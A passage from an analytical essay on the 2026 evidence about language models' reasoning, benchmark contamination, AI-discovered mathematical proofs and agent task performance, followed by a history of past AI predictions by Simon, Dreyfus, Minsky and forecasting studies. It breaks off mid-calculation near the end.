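This arithmetic is relevant to the best-known sceptical experiment of 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023.

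Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method didn't prevent the collapse. One model could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong within about five moves in a puzzle where pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

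Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some of the river puzzles the models failed had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program that produced the moves. Lawsen later called his reply a joke paper, but his point about the river puzzles is correct.

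*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments from *The Illusion of Thinking*. When tested only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages, so output limits didn't fully explain their failures.

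In a third reply, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) addressed the errors by asking a model for one move at a time and having several copies vote on each move. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to discover it. Apple's experiment therefore found a real weakness in how models of early 2025 carried out long procedures alone, but it doesn't support a claim about language models in general.

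### Have the models seen the answers before?

Landgrebe and Smith object that high benchmark scores often reflect contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

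The same audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to distrust high scores, but while memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. The 59.4% applies only to problems that the model had failed, not to the whole benchmark.

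Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with private code, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap exists partly because the newer problems are harder. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination (test material in the training data) is consistently reliable. A developer's assurance that a test is uncontaminated is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders kept the test secret.

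The objection clearly applies to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model receives their grids as numbers that each stand for a colour. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. Its training data must have contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. Few of the hidden test puzzles would then be really new to the model, even if none of them were in its training data.

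ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. When it announced a contest prize, ARC Prize said that the hidden games "can't be memorized". Developers could still train on many similar games, which might explain some of the rapid rise in scores. Such training would make Astra's achievement less general, but Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each hidden game.

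Prior knowledge of the game in EBR-bench should raise a model's score both with and without practice, so it wouldn't create a learning gain and might hide one. *EdgeBench* hides its marking criteria from the agents, but some of its tasks, such as the gravitational-wave analysis, come from published research that models may have read. Such contamination could raise their starting scores and help them use feedback, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the continuous run and the restarts, since the same model did both. Contamination doesn't explain the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, because having seen a question before should make a model more reliable.

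Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* to support their prediction about sequences absent from the training data. Astra's performance on the hidden games is much stronger evidence, and it counts against that prediction. They could answer that a deterministic game is a "logic system" in their sense, not a complex system. That would be consistent with their theory, but it would narrow their prediction to failure in open, changing environments rather than on unfamiliar material in general.

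## Discoveries and long projects by AI systems in use

When an AI system solves a problem that nobody had ever solved, it is much harder for a sceptic to suggest that the model had seen something similar in training, as they can with almost any benchmark score. AI systems solved many such problems in mathematics in 2026, and two results from the end of the year came with fairly detailed accounts of what the AI systems and the people each did.

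### An operator with no invariant subspace

A rule that doubles the horizontal coordinate of every point in a plane and triples the vertical one keeps points on the horizontal axis on that axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. A quarter-turn about the origin has an invariant line only if coordinates can be complex numbers. The turn sends $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$, so it sends $(1,i)$ to $(-i,1)$, which is $-i$ times the original point. The line through that point and the origin is therefore invariant. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear rule with complex coordinates has an invariant line in any finite number of dimensions, which helps mathematicians break complicated rules into simpler pieces.

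The invariant subspace problem concerns a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each point is an endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and these points form a Hilbert space. One rule, or operator, shifts every number in the list one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. It has no invariant line, but the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace, because they still begin with 0 after the shift. The question is whether every linear operator that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space.

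In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes. A gap was found within days, and they withdrew the proof when they couldn't close it. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, with Claude as its only author, proving that the answer is no.

Claude built its operator from blocks. Each block acts on finitely many dimensions and is nilpotent, meaning that applying it enough times sends every point to the origin. For example, shifting a list of three numbers one place to the right, with a zero filling the gap and the last number dropped, leaves only zeros after three steps. Claude coupled copies of a block to make larger ones, and the operator is the limit of this process. The proof shows that an invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction.

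Claude took the idea of using blocks from a construction that OpenAI had published in October, which it read on 5 November while working on the problem. OpenAI had built an operator without *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which are those mapped into themselves by every operator that commutes with the original one. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) This was an easier target. Copying the method would have failed, because OpenAI separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator, and the subspace such a projection maps onto is automatically invariant. Claude instead coupled its blocks with small perturbations, and had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, notes that Anthropic has not named the exact model.

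Anthropic also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. It can't check whether the formal statement is the question mathematicians meant to ask, so a person has to do that. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unpacked the definitions and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians found counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s.

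The auditors reran the proof in three separate checkers. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, meaning that points inside it can't approach a limit outside it. Without that requirement the theorem is false, because for any nonzero $x$, the finite linear combinations of $x$, $Tx$, $T^2x$ and so on form an invariant subspace of the operator $T$ that never fills the whole space. The checker rejected the altered proof.

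### Quantum speed-ups on random data

Some quantum algorithms are exponentially faster than any known ordinary method because they exploit a hidden pattern in the problem. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a quantum computer has no exponential advantage on random data, which almost never contain such a pattern. They measured speed by how many times the computer has to look at its input.

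According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, they turned the question into one about polynomials. Let $f$ be the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" to a given string of bits. If the algorithm looks at its input only a few times, $f$ is a polynomial of low degree $d$. The conjecture is that, for some fixed number $C$, every such polynomial satisfies

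$$\max_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f)\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{d}\right)^{C}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ measures how much $f$ varies over random inputs, and $\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)$ is the average squared change in $f$ when bit $i$ flips. So if $f$ varies a lot, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.

An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, fixes that bit's value in the polynomial, and repeats until $f$ hardly varies. The average of $f$ is then a good estimate. If $f$ is the average of 10,000 bits, no single bit changes it by more than 0.0001, but the computer can estimate it as one half without reading any bits, because $f$ is within 0.01 of one half for about 95% of random inputs. The conjecture rules out a low-degree polynomial that varies a lot even though no single bit has much influence.

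The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November 2026. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that PSI's research system ran several instances of an Anthropic model that was not yet public, and had a complete proof on the third day. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. David Turturean of PSI built the system, gave it the problem and reviewed the paper, and he takes responsibility for the paper's correctness.

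The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Root.cz explains that its key step is a new inequality, which the system found by using determinants to pair up binary inputs. Two independent implementations of Lean checked the four final theorems, though one theorem relies on an earlier human result that nobody has formalised. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case in August, read the proof and called it a huge result. Aaronson wrote that he considered the proof correct but didn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

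### Do the models only recombine what they have read?

These two results contradict the common claim that language models can only recombine their training data, if the claim means that models can't get beyond the arguments in that data. PSI's system found an inequality that was new to the experts, and Claude changed a published construction at the point where copying it wouldn't have worked. In another sense the claim is true of every proof, since a proof combines known rules and earlier theorems, whoever writes it.

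Before these results, the philosophers Dean and Naibo made a more precise sceptical case in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*. They counted a question as significant if it appeared on an influential list such as the Millennium Problems, and observed that automated methods had settled only minor questions. Those methods mostly used brute force, which means trying candidates one after another with little guidance from the mathematics. Brute force can show that some number has a property by finding one, but it can't show that every number does, because the search would never end.

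That fairly described the examples they studied, but it is now out of date. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list, in under four days (El Mostrador, *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos*, 2026). The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns every low-degree polynomial of a certain kind, so checking examples could never prove it.

Proving the invariant subspace result took an argument, although the result needs only one operator and might look like a successful search. Claude's operator is an infinite object, and showing that it works means excluding infinitely many possible subspaces. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg raised a similar objection about search in July, when Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial functions meeting a certain condition can always be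 run in reverse. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he says that people find it hard to check huge numbers of polynomials but machines don't. His point is reasonable for a formula that anyone can verify by calculation, but Claude's operator can't be checked that way.

Dean and Naibo also used complexity theory to argue that proving theorems will stay hard, because no feasible method can settle every mathematical statement. Like other worst-case results, this result limits only fully general methods, and they acknowledge that mathematicians care about particular statements.

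Other critics make narrower claims. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford thinks that AI has widened the range of things people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed an approach that mathematicians had been developing for years. Both of the results described here also rest on earlier work, but so do most theorems proved by people, so this doesn't distinguish machines from people. Abouzaid may still be right that none of these systems has yet opened a new field.

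Successes like these are poor evidence of how often models succeed. OpenAI said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than a hundred other open problems, but it didn't specify which, and readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems the model tried. OpenAI's February attempt at First Proof gave a better idea because the set of problems was fixed. According to OKdiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, OpenAI concluded that one of its ten proposed solutions was wrong and that it had controlled the process less tightly than intended.

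### Producing something new and getting better at it

El Colombiano's *Resuelve las matemáticas, resuelve todo* describes a letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argued that solving a famous problem was a sign that somebody had found new ideas and methods worth studying, and was never the real goal.

A person who solves a new problem has usually also learned something. A mathematician who spends a year on a hard proof will probably be better prepared for the next one. A model with frozen weights can produce a proof that is new to the world and start its next project with exactly the abilities it had before. A proof's novelty depends on what other people already knew, so it doesn't show that the system itself has changed. General open-ended learning requires the system to change, because skill can't accumulate otherwise.

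Within a single project, both systems clearly used what they had found. Claude's proof of 14 November drew on a construction it had read nine days earlier. After the first proof, PSI set its system to work on related problems, and the system improved the result twice. But neither company appears to have reported that its system got better at other problems as a result. PSI's improvements resemble the rising scores in *EdgeBench*, where an agent may simply have had a better piece of work to build on. PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, says the company is developing memory systems for research, so its agents may keep more in future.

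Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. It doubted this result at first and needed some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training had taught it that open problems are hard and AI models are limited.

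A person would probably be bolder after an experience like that. If Claude's weights didn't change, it would have had the same doubts in its next session, unless somebody gave it a note about what had happened. Anthropic published detailed transcripts, and developers can train later models on such material. Skill would then accumulate from one model to the next, though not within any single model, and people would still decide what each one learned from. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik are referring to this arrangement when they say that engineers do the real learning.

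By November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had worked with AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. The failure in August and the proof in November don't establish that the system's skill grew, because a newer model, more computing time or different human help could produce the same sequence. Testing for growing skill would require a control group of copies of the same system attempting the same problem without the earlier experience. Companies trying to solve a famous problem have little reason to pay for that.

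Skill can also accumulate outside any one system. Claude learned from OpenAI's paper, and other models can now learn from Claude's. Human mathematicians likewise build on each other's work instead of rediscovering the whole subject. This can continue only if others can use what the machines produce. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that an important result may soon have a verified proof that no human can understand. Such a proof would not meet, for human observers, the learnability condition that Hughes and colleagues set for open-endedness. Claude's operator seems to meet it, because the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation.

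A correct result can still be hard to build on. In another project, six mathematicians had spent over two years translating Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into a form that a computer could check. Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., used their plan to finish the translation in five days, at a cost of more than $100,000. Its code still needed months of human work to be useful, El Colombiano reports.

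Long software projects also leave it unclear whether what agents learn accumulates. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* lists a project in which a single engineer used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they built a prototype operating system that could start up a computer. Work on that scale requires agents to record decisions and rely on each other's code. The project shows that a group of models can stay organised for over a week, but not that the same agents would build a second operating system faster.

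### Research tasks and freelance projects

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to judge whether an AI system has done it well. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed tasks from its own researchers without help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

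Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and that choice alone could change the average success rate. If they gave the agents only those two types of work, in equal amounts, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If they then noticed that the agents were better at monitoring and made it 80% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Selection can also lower the rate, because people may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI's doubling in seven months is probably too large for selection alone to explain, but newer models could explain it even if no agent learned on the job.

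Google DeepMind's figures seem less impressive. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 46%, because DeepMind counted changes to its code, including those where a person had only a small part, while OpenAI counted complete tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate. We can't tell from either figure whether people were supplying knowledge that the agents lacked or checking work that was already good enough. Reviewers also check a new employee's code, but they usually find less to correct as the employee learns the job. Evidence that reviewers find less to correct over time in the work of one unchanged model would be much more relevant to continual learning than the overall percentage.

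The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, compares AI agents with people more directly. It uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often evaluators consider an agent's finished work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

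Anthropic ran a test that others had designed, so it had less freedom than a company that chooses its own tasks. But like OpenAI and DeepMind, it was reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't recheck a judgement about a freelance project as easily as they can rerun a Lean proof. The large rise in scores is strong evidence against any claim that language models can't do varied professional work. However, each project in the index is a separate job, so an agent could eventually score 100% without using anything it learned on one project in another.

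## The record of past predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The proofs of 2026 qualify, but they came 59 years after his deadline. People often cite such forecasts as a reason to distrust today's optimists. Sceptics have also been wrong, including about several tasks that computers mastered soon after somebody had declared them out of reach.

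### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

Simon gave his talk in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with his colleague Allen Newell, and it appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include the four predictions, all for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
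2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon added that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he said only that this would happen in "a visible future", without giving a date. He had some evidence, since one program was finding proofs in logic, another played a fair game of checkers, and a third designed small electric motors. Each handled only one kind of problem, but he expected the harder kinds to follow quickly.

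The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, after forty years rather than the predicted ten. The psychology prediction failed. Nobody can judge the music prediction without first deciding which critics count.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), he gave forecasters a rule, apparently in mockery: "Never make negative predictions." Simon still defended the predictions in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and writing that he would make them again. The forecasts had a ten-year deadline, so his assessment is hard to accept unless a prediction that comes true late can still count as a success.

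Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those involving rough terrain or face-to-face contact.

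But people can have a comparative advantage at a task without being better at it than machines. Suppose a machine does ten times as much office work in an hour as a person, and twice as much gardening. An employer with only a few machines should use them in the office and leave the gardening to people. So Simon's economics is consistent with his prediction taken literally, and that prediction had failed by 1980.

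Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote cautiously in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is at most thirty years, that prediction had failed by 1997. In an interview published that year, Minsky recalled having believed that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", a line he credited to his colleague John McCarthy. Muehlhauser couldn't find McCarthy saying anything like it before 1977, and Minsky's recollection doesn't fit what he wrote in 1967.

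The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. In 1970 he publicly pushed his guess back sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

Claims about what computers can't do are even older. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Guerzhoy treats this as an early argument against systems like language models. The argument applies poorly to a trained network, because developers know how to specify the training but not the skill that results.

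The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he quoted Simon's four predictions, compared them with what had happened since, and found a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. For example, Herbert Gelernter, whose program could prove theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not.

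Dreyfus explained the difficulties by arguing that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack. They are vaguely aware of things they aren't attending to, they can tell what is essential in a situation, and they can leave a meaning ambiguous until they need to settle it. People mostly pick up such know-how from examples and practice, without learning explicit rules. He then sorted intelligent activities into four kinds:

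| Kind of activity | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Learning nonsense syllables | Yes |
| Everyday activity that depends on context | Translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, noughts and crosses | Yes |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Only to a small extent |

His argument about chess runs roughly as follows:

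1. A program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it has to evaluate positions along the way.
2. To do that it needs definitions of terms such as "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is coming.
3. Those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger, so a complete definition goes round in a circle.
4. A programmer can cut the circle with a fixed, crude definition, and the program will play crudely. Otherwise the program will never finish evaluating.

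On this view, a human player avoids the problem by making "danger" only as precise as the position requires. The argument's weak point is its fourth step, because Deep Blue evaluated positions with fixed rules and made up for the rules' faults by examining an enormous number of positions.

Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" and that the boundary of what computers could do was "near". Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, then arranged for him to play against a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a newsletter printed the game beside the remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

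The remark is in the present tense, but Dreyfus had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near, and Papert pressed him on this. If Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable. If only a world-champion program would count, he had given no reason to doubt that computers could reach ordinary human skill. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do. This was a good question, since by one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the late 1950s.

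Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, and impressive in hindsight. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the explicit rules of the time. This reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", and his long-term hope was for machines that weren't digital. The method Dreyfus claimed would fail was digital computing itself. That claim is false, since neural networks on digital computers now translate languages and recognise distorted patterns.

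Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested in 1961 that such tasks might need a machine whose individual components had no simple, easily described function. A trained neural network fits this description well, yet it runs as a program on an ordinary computer. Dreyfus was right that the tasks needed a different kind of processing, but wrong to think that this required a different kind of machine.

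Dreyfus later narrowed his criticism to symbolic AI, as the title of *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) suggests. In 2007 he declared that he had won because the other side had given up. The revival of neural networks began about five years later.

Kasparov made a similar mistake about chess. After beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors in 1989, he reasoned that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays. He thought that was impossible, so he concluded that no computer could beat him. Eight years later he lost to Deep Blue, which couldn't write plays. Many of the first AI researchers had also believed that great chess requires the core of human intellect, but they expected progress in chess to bring general intelligence.

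### Perceptrons and the Lighthill report

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. Transformer quotes The New York Times, which described the perceptron as the "embryo" of a computer that would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper gave no deadline. The perceptron never did these things, but today's neural networks can talk, see and write.

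In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute certain functions. The simplest case has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network answers yes when

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>\theta$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are its weights and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one input is 1. It must answer no to (0, 0), so $\theta$ can't be negative. It must answer yes to (1, 0) and to (0, 1), so both weights must be greater than $\theta$. But then

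$$w_1+w_2>2\theta\ge\theta$$

and the network also answers yes to (1, 1), which is wrong. No amount of training can fix this. A second layer can, though. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit answers yes if the first is on and the second is off.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem for deeper networks, only a conjecture that adding layers wouldn't help much. Guerzhoy takes them to have argued more broadly that even networks with several layers couldn't, in practice, represent complex functions at the sizes then available. That may have been true of the hardware of 1969, but it isn't true in general. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing as a result of Minsky and Papert's book.

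Papert complained in 1968 that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable. Minsky and Papert made a similar leap from the limits of one design in their conjecture about deeper networks. They kept the conjecture separate from their theorems, but funders apparently paid less attention to the difference.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government and concluded that the field had not had the impact its researchers had promised. His conclusion was fair, but it was more a judgement of the previous twenty years than a forecast. The government still relied on it to end support for AI research at all but two universities. That decision made sense only if useful results were still far off, but by 1986 one program that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Britain had restored the funding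 by then. The program did only one job, though, so its success didn't show that Lighthill was wrong to doubt more general machines.

### From Go to language models

After Deep Blue's victory, attention turned to Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. Hut had said only "may", so his forecast wasn't strictly false, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly wrong.

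Experts also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. Levermore (2023) compared forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers with later progress. He judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

Several predictions about language models failed within a year or two, including Bender and Koller's doubt about "three plus five." LeCun made another in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

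LeCun had said that text couldn't teach the fact at all, which is a stronger claim than the reply he could make now, that describing what happens to the object isn't the same as having a working picture of it. In 2025, before leaving Meta, he made a claim that is much harder to refute: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The models' success with the table doesn't count against this claim, because it is about whether scaling will lead to human-level AI, not about any particular thing LLMs can't learn.

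In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that human-level language requires symbolic reasoning. If the title meant that progress was about to stall, it was wrong. Marcus can fairly point out that today's best systems often write and run programs, which brings in symbolic reasoning from outside the network, though his critics can answer that the network writes those programs.

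Marcus made a more useful prediction two months later, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet. The bet listed five things he expected AI to still be unable to do in 2029. One was converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. That prediction already looks doubtful after Gauss's work on Viazovska's proof, although Gauss followed a human plan. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which seems a safer prediction.

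In a 2023 essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors suggested that programs like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to people. Current models correctly explain that other people can't talk to John. More recently, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating AI from humans, but that gap also closed quickly.

### Sceptics who were right

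In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1984, a panel of experts still disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government cancelled its funding for such projects. Good automatic translation turned out to be possible, but it took decades more, so the committee was right about the near future, which was all its claim covered.

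Shannon wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons within "the next decade or two", unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He also called the question of what to do about machines smarter than people "a long way in the future". Alan Turing had predicted that by the year 2000 computers could often pass as human in conversation. Dreyfus judged this highly unlikely in his 1998 lecture, and it didn't happen.

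The first known survey of experts, from 1972, also shows more caution than the famous quotations. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach the intelligence of a human adult. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Machines had not reached that level by 2022, so only the last group could still be right.

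All these sceptics said either that human-level AI would not arrive soon or that it would not arrive within a stated number of years. Those forecasts could be right even if machine learning can, in principle, achieve general open-ended learning. Most would have been just as accurate if human-level AI had arrived soon after the stated period ended.

### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the main attempt to study such forecasts systematically. It draws on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

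Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer to a survey. Some cases required guesswork. For example, "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date.

The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. The most common was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts and 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

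Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts predict no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion rests on a mistake. The spreadsheet had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. An expert who gave a reasoned argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

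Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

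The groups are small, but their predictions now differ. People working on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Predictions still cluster around twenty years in every group except the last.

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a related collection of 65 by individuals came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts had ties to the futurists, and searchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. Armstrong's method also counts a whole survey as one entry, so the 1972 survey of 67 cautious computer scientists would carry no more weight than one enthusiast's forecast.

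Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed gave about the same range of waiting times as the rest. They took this as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due had failed. A 1990 forecast for 2050 couldn't yet count as a failure, however poor its reasoning.

Always answering "twenty years" isn't necessarily foolish either. Suppose the decisive discovery has the same chance, $p$, of happening in any year. The chance of still waiting after $t$ years is $(1-p)^t$, and this equals one half at twenty years if $p$ is about 3.4%. After twenty years without success, someone who still believes in that $p$ should again say "twenty years". But the chance of waiting sixty years would be only

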